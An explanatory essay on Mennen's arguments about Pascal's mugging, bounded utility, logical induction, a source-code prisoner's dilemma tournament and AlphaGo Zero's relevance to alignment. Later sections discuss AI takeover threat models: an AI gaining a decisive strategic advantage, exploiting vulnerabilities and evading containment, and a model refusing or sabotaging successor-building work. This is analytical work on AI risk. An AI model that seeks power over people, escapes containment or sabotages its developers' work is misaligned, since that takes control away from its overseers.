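Mennen argued for a bound using a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people. Later discussions often use 3↑↑↑3 as the number. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many 3s.

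3↑↑↑3 has far too many digits to write out, but a short program can compute it. A Solomonoff prior penalises long programs rather than large numbers, so it makes the stranger's story improbable, but not nearly improbable enough to offset the size of 3↑↑↑3. The expected number of lives at stake is therefore still astronomical. Yudkowsky worried that, although a person would dismiss the stranger, an AI that strictly followed the calculation would hand over the money.

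Mennen observed that basically everyone agrees they shouldn't pay, however many lives the stranger mentions. He took this as evidence that human utility is bounded, since an agent with unbounded utility would pay five dollars for even a tiny chance of a good enough outcome.

In that trade the chance stays fixed while the prize grows, but in the mugging the stranger may become less believable as the number gets bigger. Someone whose trust falls as fast as the stakes rise can refuse every mugger and still have unbounded utility, so Mennen needed to show that people's trust doesn't fall that fast.

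### The leverage penalty

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, proposed that a claim that you alone can affect n people should be treated as about n times less probable, which offsets the n-fold increase in lives at stake. He took the idea from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person among n has a unique power over all the others, a randomly chosen person has only a 1/n chance of being that person. Yudkowsky combined this leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, and he could see no other good way to make expected utilities converge.

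People can still think that they matter under the penalty. Yudkowsky estimated that humans might now influence the equivalent of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, and that the prior probability of being in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming those odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more by looking around a room on Earth.

Yudkowsky himself showed that the penalty gives strange results with much larger numbers. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations that fit everything we know about dark energy, and they imply that our descendants could number a googolplex, which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. A firm believer in the penalty must reject the equations, whatever the data. They must also keep disbelieving the mugger after he tears open the sky, because by Yudkowsky's estimate, a century of sensory experience can't favour one hypothesis over another by more than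 a factor of 10 to the power 10²⁶, which is negligible beside 3↑↑↑3.

This person might pay anyway. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger's story is true than if it is false, the probability of the story rises to 10⁹/3↑↑↑3, and paying saves a billion lives in expectation. Yudkowsky was nervous about someone who pays while claiming to find the story so improbable. He expected that if he saw the sky open, he would instead decide that his original probability had been a mistake. He thought a reasoner with limited computing power could revise the probability at that point without having done so earlier, when somebody merely described the scene.

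Mennen rejected this defence. If you would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest after seeing the sky open, and you think the chance of seeing that is 10⁻¹², then your probability now should be at least 10⁻¹⁵. If your probability really is 1/3↑↑↑3, you should think there is at most a 10¹⁵/3↑↑↑3 chance of ever having good reason to raise it to 10⁻¹⁵. Mennen suggested never giving a factual hypothesis a probability much below 1 in 10^(10²⁶). He argued that the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 doesn't force anyone lower, because a human can't consider that many separate hypotheses.

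Mennen also proposed a test with ordinary stakes. In it, the mugger tears open the sky, then adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some unlikely claim X is also true. Later you can bet on X with someone else. Mennen thought you would bet on X if the odds were good enough, which would make no sense if you were still practically certain that the mugger was lying.

The test is not quite decisive. You can accept the leverage penalty and still believe that the mugger has extraordinary powers, because the penalty rules out only the number of lives he claims. You might then bet on X because someone who can tear open the sky probably knows a lot, even if he exaggerates. The argument about anticipated evidence is stronger, because it applies to anyone who admits that they would change their mind.

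### The copies and the Matrix Lord

Mennen's other objection concerned an ideal reasoner who uses updateless decision theory, the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Such an agent compares the results of a policy across every situation it might be in, rather than asking how likely it is to be the one person with special influence.

He imagined a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix Lord, a being with power over simulated worlds, disguises himself as an ordinary human and approaches one of them. He describes his powers without proof and kills all the other copies unless this one pays him $5. None of the others has a similar encounter. This story is extremely improbable, but the leverage penalty can't reduce its probability to 1/3↑↑↑3, because the story doesn't specify that you are the copy he approaches. With linear utility, a policy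 of paying looks far better than refusing.

A commenter pointed out that the argument leaves out another possible world, with just as many copies but no Matrix Lords, where ordinary swindlers tell some of the copies the same story. If this happens to one copy in ten billion, a policy of paying costs 3↑↑↑3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × $5 in that world. The benefit of paying a real Matrix Lord is also multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, so the huge number cancels. If a life is worth $10 million, paying is the better policy only if the Matrix Lord's world is more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ times as probable as the swindlers' world. The commenter added that paying might still be right after the sky opens, because swindlers can't easily fake that.

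Mennen replied, "Yes, it looks like you're right", and later extended the objection in a follow-up. A world with N = 3↑↑↑3 copies and only swindlers favours refusing. But there could be a world with N² copies, where N of them meet real Matrix Lords who each control the fate of N others, and this favours paying. A world with N² copies and only swindlers favours refusing again, one with N³ copies and N² Matrix Lords favours paying, and so on.

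Mennen compared this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 when grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … and 1 when grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, but doesn't converge. The problem is worse for the worlds of copies, because each larger population multiplies the stakes by N but is hardly any harder to describe. Linear utility therefore doesn't determine whether to pay or refuse.

Yudkowsky had introduced the leverage penalty to prevent this. It can do so for one person choosing one action, because the factor of 1/n cancels the n lives. But an updateless agent chooses for all its copies together, so the number of copies multiplies the stakes again. Mennen pointed out that the argument for the penalty gives no reason to think the expected population is finite.

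The same difficulty affects the probability that a given mugger is honest. The self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about your place in the world, gives more weight to worlds with more people in your situation. It divides the expected number of people who meet honest muggers by the expected number who meet any mugger, and this ratio is undefined if the expected population is infinite. The self-sampling assumption instead treats you as a random member of whatever population exists, and can give a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3.

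Mennen argued that linear utility corresponds to the first rule. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and each person may bet $2 to win $1 that there are two. In the larger world both people win, for a total gain of $2, and in the smaller world one person loses $2. Betting breaks even on average, so someone who counts everyone equally should accept odds of up to 2:1 on the larger world. The self-indication assumption gives the same odds.

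Some readers had concluded from the first post that they should pay the mugger. Mennen now said that his method there had been a mistake. He had avoided the convergence problem by considering a finite set of salient outcomes, but the answer depends on which outcomes one includes. He now concluded that linear utility isn't compatible with any coherent preferences.

That is slightly too strong. LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* warns that results of this kind, including a proof by Peter de Blanc, don't show that every agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent. Christiano's readers noted that such an agent can still have coherent preferences over a restricted set of lotteries. But that set would have to exclude the worlds of N, N² and N³ copies, and anyone who has followed the argument can now give those worlds some probability.

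### A finite amount of reality

Linear utility would converge if the universe contained a fixed total amount of reality. Each experience would have a share of it, called its measure, and the shares would add up to 1. The value of the world would then be the average of local values, weighted by measure. If no local value can exceed some limit, the average can't exceed that limit either.

Suppose you think your own measure is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a mugger claims to control minds with 3↑↑↑3 times your measure, his claim implies that your measure is at most 1/3↑↑↑3, since the total can't exceed 1. If you give that less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, you can refuse, because the most he could control is everything, which by your estimate is only 10¹⁰⁰ times as important as you.

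Yudkowsky had suggested that a similar picture might underlie his two penalties. In this picture, simpler universes get more "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name for something he found confusing, and each universe divides its share among its contents. Mennen agreed that a finite measure removes his own strongest objection. But he doubted that such a measure physically exists, and an agent that isn't certain it does still needs preferences for the case where it doesn't. If the measure is only a matter of taste, he could see no reason to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience in another.

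One reader answered that it seems impossible to care equally about every place in an infinite multiverse, so we can't have preferences without some weighting of places. The reader added that this weighting could be natural without being physically real. Mennen accepted that natural weightings might exist, but said an infinite universe could be so uniform that no place is easier to pick out than any other. When the reader asked what should replace linear utility, Mennen said human value was too complicated for any rule that simple.

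### Refusing as a policy

Two days after Mennen's first post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered a way to refuse the mugger without a bound or a leverage penalty. He argued that muggers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over money at gunpoint. Similarly, if we paid people who made unsupported claims about huge numbers, more people would make them. Mowshowitz would refuse at first but pay if the mugger then opened the sky, because someone who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars.

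Mennen replied that hardly anyone would discover or exploit a willingness to pay. If false muggers did become a problem, a sensible agent could pay until they became too frequent or demanded too much. If 3↑↑↑3 lives were 3↑↑↑3 times as important as one, even a minute chance of an honest mugger would outweigh all the money lost to false ones. Another commenter made the same objection. Mowshowitz answered that his policy also affects similar agents in other worlds, and that he does give such offers an extremely low probability before meeting a mugger. This second point brings back the tiny probabilities he had hoped to avoid.

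Mowshowitz also argued that an AI serving an effectively unlimited number of possible people would need effectively unbounded utility, even if each person's utility were bounded. Mennen saw no need to give people who don't yet exist a direct say in the AI's design, since existing people already care about them. This fits his earlier argument about adding up utilities, which assumes a fixed population. With a finite number of people, a weighted sum of their bounded utility functions is also bounded.

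### Intuitions about huge numbers

Mennen's case depends heavily on what people would choose, and people are bad at imagining large numbers. One commenter suspected that they treat 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰² as if they were 100 and 102, and tentatively said he would take the gamble. Another pointed out that we often feel no more strongly about 10,000 lives than about 1,000, and that we try to correct this on reflection.

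Mennen accepted the correction and explained why it works. Both numbers are tiny compared with the world's population, so valuing them at anything other than ten to one would put an oddly sharp bend in the utility function. That reason doesn't apply when the whole future is at stake. The reply is sound, but it removes only one argument for linearity. A person who thinks each life matters equally may still think that preferring the sure 10¹⁰⁰ lives shows a failure of imagination.

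Others said that people value experiences for their own sake, so an experience shouldn't lose value because similar ones occur elsewhere. Mennen answered with an example in which you can save either Alice or Bob, and you learn that a copy of Alice is safely on her way to a distant planet. He thought this was a reason to save Bob, because the choice is a matter of life or death for Bob but "merely a matter of one life or two for Alice."

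The example works because the two Alices are nearly identical, whereas a civilisation of 10¹⁰² people could be very varied. One commenter suggested that an experience counts only the first time it occurs. There are enough possible experiences to make an enormous future valuable, but far fewer than 3↑↑↑3, so this rule would bound utility and weaken the mugger's threat. It would not settle whether to take Mennen's gamble. Mennen preferred to discount experiences gradually according to their similarity, since a long chain of imperceptible changes can connect two very different experiences.

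### The price of a bound

Philosophers now discuss these questions under the name fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a good is better than a sure thing if the good is large enough. Harris's *Summary* of one paper gives an example about charity. You can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets that will very probably save a life, or on research into brain simulations that could let valuable life continue indefinitely but are probably physically impossible. If the research has the higher expected value, should you choose it?

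Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that every theory has one of three unattractive results. On a reckless theory, it is right to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormously better. On a timid theory, it is sometimes right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

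Suppose you are certain to get a future with ten billion happy people. Someone offers to multiply the population by a million if you accept a 1% cut in its probability, from 100% to 99%. This looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, from 99% to 98.01%. After 2,300 such trades, the chance of getting anything is less than one in ten billion. If your utility is bounded, you will eventually refuse a trade, even though it looks just as good as the others. If extinction has utility 0, then once the promised future has more than 99% of the maximum possible utility, no increase in population can make up for a 1% cut in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call views that refuse such trades "timid", and Mennen's is one of them.

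Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argued that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. One of his objections is that they make our choices depend on remote events we can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. A simple bounded function shows how this can happen. Let a history with P happy lives have utility P/(P + 100 billion), and compare two options:

| Lives already lived | 100 billion more for certain | Even chance of a trillion more or none |
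|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The sure thing is better if nobody has lived before, and the gamble is better if 100 billion people have. An agent with this function might need to know how many ancient Egyptians there were before deciding what to do now. Mennen was willing to let distant people affect our choices, and gave the example of respecting the wishes of the dead. But this function depends on the number of Egyptians rather than their wishes, and his example gives no reason to care about the number.

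But this kind of objection doesn't clearly favour fanaticism. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) found that the general principles behind Wilkinson's argument, and behind a related one by Beckstead and Thomas about strange dependence on space and time, are inconsistent with fanaticism too. Only restricted versions of the principles support it. The sequence of million-fold trades doesn't rely on those principles, so it is the harder problem for Mennen.

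## What did he argue about how AI systems reason, learn and become dangerous?

An agent can't compare expected utilities until it has worked out what its options lead to, and it may not have time to do that even when it has all the information. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic or computation settles but the reasoner hasn't worked out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) illustrates it with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. The usual rules of probability don't allow for this uncertainty, because they give equivalent statements the same probability, which makes a reasoner certain of every theorem from the start.

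Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, relaxes this standard. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as odds at which the reasoner will bet. The usual rules require that no bookmaker can ever offer the reasoner a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. A logical inductor only has to ensure that no bookmaker with an efficient strategy can win unlimited amounts while risking a limited amount. If it kept giving a probability of 1/2 to finding a 7 at later and later places in π, a bookmaker could profit by betting against 7 each time, so its probability has to settle near 1/10. This guarantee is about the long run. One of Yuan's readers also noted that nobody can direct the method to look for evidence on a particular question.

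Mennen has written about logical induction with incomputable sequences. His most concrete work on reasoning with limited time came earlier, in 2013, when he ran a tournament in which computer programs had ten seconds to work out what another program would do.

### Programs that can read each other

The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Mennen set out the rules in *Prisoners dilemma with visible source code*. Each program received its opponent's source code and had to output "C" or "D". It played every other entry once, and the entry with the highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

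If your opponent can read your code, your choice of program can change what your opponent does. One commenter had tested this on people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box containing a small sum. These people take both because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. But when the commenter asked them to write a program that the predictor would read before filling the boxes, they said they would write one that takes only the closed box. Updateless decision theory recommends taking only the closed box in both versions.

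The simplest way for a program to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Mennen banned entrants from copying each other's code, so they needed another method. A program could run its opponent's code to see what it would do. Mennen's sample entry cooperated with any program that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. A program can easily fool this test by cooperating with unconditional cooperators and defecting against everyone else.

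Another idea was a program that does whatever its opponent would do to it. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so a commenter suggested that each should cooperate without simulating the other in a small share of cases. If that share is 1 in 20, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. Against an opponent that always defects, this program cooperates only 1 time in 20.

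*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. A commenter then ran the whole tournament another 100 times and got a different order:

| Entry | Behaviour | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
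| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | Designed as a mimic, but defected every time | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |

Much of the original ranking was due to luck. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 in the original run, but their averages in the reruns were within 0.1 of each other.

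Quinn's nine-second wait was meant to hurt programs that simulated their opponents. A program that ran Quinn's entry twice would use up its ten seconds and score 0, when it could have scored 1 by defecting. Mennen had designed the payoffs so that nobody would gain from making an opponent fail, and Quinn's entry did get the same point either way. But taking a point from a rival still improved its chances of finishing first.

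Several commenters objected more broadly that a contest with one winner isn't really a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. Among four players, if A and B cooperate with each other and every other pair defects, A scores 4 and ties for first place. If every pair cooperates except A and D, A scores 5 but finishes behind B and C, who have 6. An entrant who cares about the prize rather than points prefers the first case, despite the lower score.

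The tournament is therefore weak evidence about whether capable agents could cooperate by reading each other's code. One commenter thought people who wrote complicated programs had prepared for each other and neglected the simple programs, which were a large share of the entries. In a rerun with new entries, someone could easily detect the random players and defect against them.

### What AlphaGo Zero shows about alignment

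AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Its developer, DeepMind (2017), reported that it won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion. Christiano described its training in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* and compared it with his own proposal for training AI systems that do what people want.

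AlphaGo Zero learns two functions. The policy predicts which move the program will end up choosing, and the value function predicts who will win from a given position. To choose a move, the program uses both to guide 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along promising lines of play. The search usually finds a better move than the one the policy initially rated most likely. Training then adjusts the policy to predict the move that the search chose, and the value function to predict the winner. These improvements make the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

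Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a weak AI assistant. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to many copies of the assistant. This is slow but produces better answers than a single copy could. In the distillation step, a new assistant learns to give similar answers directly. The process then repeats with copies of the new assistant. Amplification corresponds to AlphaGo Zero's search, and distillation to training the policy.

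The comparison gives some reason to expect that such a cycle can make a system much more capable than it was at the start. Its implications for alignment, meaning whether the system is trying to do what its makers want, are less clear, because people judge a Go program only by whether it wins. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, Mennen (2018) proposed a way to separate capability from alignment in Go programs. A program is aligned but not capable if it is best described as trying to win, yet loses to moderately skilled players. It is capable but misaligned if it is very good at steering games towards something other than winning. You could build a program of this second kind by giving board positions arbitrary values and using a powerful search to reach the positions with the highest values.

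To some extent this happens in AlphaGo Zero. If the value function rates a bad position too highly, the search will favor moves that lead to it. But the search also evaluates the positions that follow, and if their values are lower, the program corrects its mistake. Mennen concluded that search increases both capability and alignment, while retraining the policy reduces both because the policy only approximates the results of the search. Since AlphaGo Zero works, the gains from search must exceed the losses from retraining.

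He thought iterated distillation and amplification should aim for the same balance. Amplification adds computing power and a human overseer, so it should improve both capability and alignment, while distillation makes both somewhat worse. Some of that damage may be unavoidable, but the next amplification has to be able to repair it.

A small loss that nobody can repair is worse in the long run than a large one that can be repaired, because it accumulates. Suppose each distillation adds 10 mistakes and the next amplification corrects half of all mistakes present. The number left after each round is 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and it never goes above 10. But if one of the 10 new mistakes is always of a kind the overseer can't recognise, there will be 50 of those after 50 rounds.

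Mennen's account of Go gives the search too much credit. Searching ahead can't correct the value function's mistake about a position if the value function makes the same mistake about every later position the search examines. AlphaGo Zero also learns from who won, which the rules of Go determine regardless of what the program predicts. A human overseer is a less reliable check, especially on questions too hard for the overseer to answer alone. AlphaGo Zero can also lose games harmlessly while it learns, but an assistant acting in the real world could do harm before the next round of training. Mennen identified what the method needs, but AlphaGo Zero gives little reason to think that human oversight can provide it.

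### Gaining power before building better AIs

Many arguments about existential risk from AI begin with an intelligence explosion, in which an AI builds a more capable AI, which builds a still more capable one, and so on. The result is an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to pursue its goals without effective human interference. In May 2017, Mennen argued in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* that an AI could gain this advantage before an intelligence explosion. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, had already pointed out that many arguments for the risk do not need an explosion, and Mennen wanted to examine how a catastrophe might happen without one.

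An AI can start an intelligence explosion if it is motivated to and is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AIs. It gains a decisive strategic advantage when it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to suit its goals. If AIs surpass humans at building AIs first, there will be an explosion, and the advantage will follow soon after. But they won't need an explosion to gain the advantage if they surpass humans at gaining power first.

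Mennen offered only a plausibility argument for the second possibility. Some mental tasks are much easier for AIs than others, relative to how hard humans find them. Programming AIs was "not yet a task that AIs can do well", so it might be one of the hardest for them. Taking over the world might also be very hard for them, but he saw no strong reason to think it was harder than programming AIs. An AI that was only moderately superhuman in some areas might find a vulnerability that no human would think of. Or it might be good enough at another kind of engineering, perhaps molecular manufacturing, to build machines that could outcompete people, if it could get the resources.

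One commenter, dogiv, thought this underestimated the opposition, because humans can use narrow AI systems to help with strategy and an AI would have to be considerably superhuman to defeat the two together. Another, turchin, pointed out that an AI could cause human extinction without seeking power. A fairly simple program might be enough if it helped someone engineer many deadly viruses. Mennen's comparison doesn't cover this kind of catastrophe, because it is about AIs that pursue their own goals.

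He also gave a reason why an AI might choose not to start an intelligence explosion. To build a more intelligent successor that shares its preferences, an AI has to solve its own version of the alignment problem. This shouldn't be hard if it has an explicit description of what it wants, but humans and most AIs don't. An AI without one might decide that a smarter successor is too dangerous to build.

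### What follows for policy

Mennen argued that an AI that tries to take over without an intelligence explosion would have a smaller lead over humans, so its attempt would be more likely to fail and containment would be more useful against it. He thought containment was probably hopeless after an explosion, though it might be possible to interrupt one as it began. A commenter replied that it is always possible to both contain an AI and give it the right goals.

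Mennen also expected the slower kind of danger to be easier to foresee and to deal with at the last minute, so people working far in advance might concentrate on intelligence explosions.

He thought alignment would probably be easier without an intelligence explosion, for two reasons. People would have a better chance to monitor the AI and step in if something went wrong, and a less powerful AI would be less able to exploit the difference between the goals its designers gave it and the goals they intended. The first reason applies to any AI that makes its attempt before an explosion, but the second applies only if no explosion ever follows. Trying to make an explosion less likely might be worthwhile, but some ways of doing this could backfire. For example, an AI without explicit preferences may be less willing to build a successor, but it is probably harder to align with human values.

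The commenter Yosarian2 noticed a gap in this analysis, arguing that if AI stalled at roughly human level, companies would probably sell many such AIs for different purposes, and no single one would be in control. Mennen called this "an important oversight on my part" and added a note saying that without an intelligence explosion, AIs would probably gain their advantage over humans much more slowly. Several or many AIs might then gain it without having such an advantage over each other. Yosarian2 added that people might also keep up for a while by enhancing their own intelligence or working closely with AIs.

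### AI research in 2026

AIs can now do much of the work of building AIs. METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, measures AIs by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results for METR and added much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, since systematic errors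 in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

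A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimated that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of it, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so she raised her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speedup at about twelve times.

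Mennen suggested that AIs might gain power first because programming AIs could be unusually hard for them. It now looks like one of their strengths, which largely removes his reason. Developers can check code automatically, which makes it easier to train AIs to write it.

AIs are weaker at choosing what to research, which is also harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Mennen says an AI starts an intelligence explosion when it surpasses human researchers by a sufficient margin, which is different from making those researchers ten times faster. Whether the speedup leads to an explosion depends partly on whether AIs improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck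 or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Mennen's central comparison doesn't depend on his outdated premise. AIs could still become able to take over before they can replace human researchers, and METR's findings on AI research don't measure how close AIs are to being able to take over. But the two abilities are less separate than he suggested. An AI that programs well enough to speed up AI research is probably also good at finding software vulnerabilities, so it may approach both thresholds together.

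His argument about successors still applies in one respect, since today's leading models have no explicit description of their preferences either. But it assumes that the AI decides whether to build a successor. At present companies make that decision, and AIs do part of the work. To prevent a successor from being built, a model would have to refuse or sabotage the work, and its developer could give the job to another model. The difficulty of aligning a successor could therefore stop an intelligence explosion only if AIs had considerable control over the research.

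The policy advice has held up better. Containment is still more promising against an AI slightly ahead of humans than against one far ahead, and the evidence from Anthropic strengthens the case for preparing early for an intelligence explosion. Mennen's point about many competing AIs now looks weaker, because he assumed that they would overtake humans slowly. If AI research speeds itself up, a company that is ahead could extend its lead before the others catch up.
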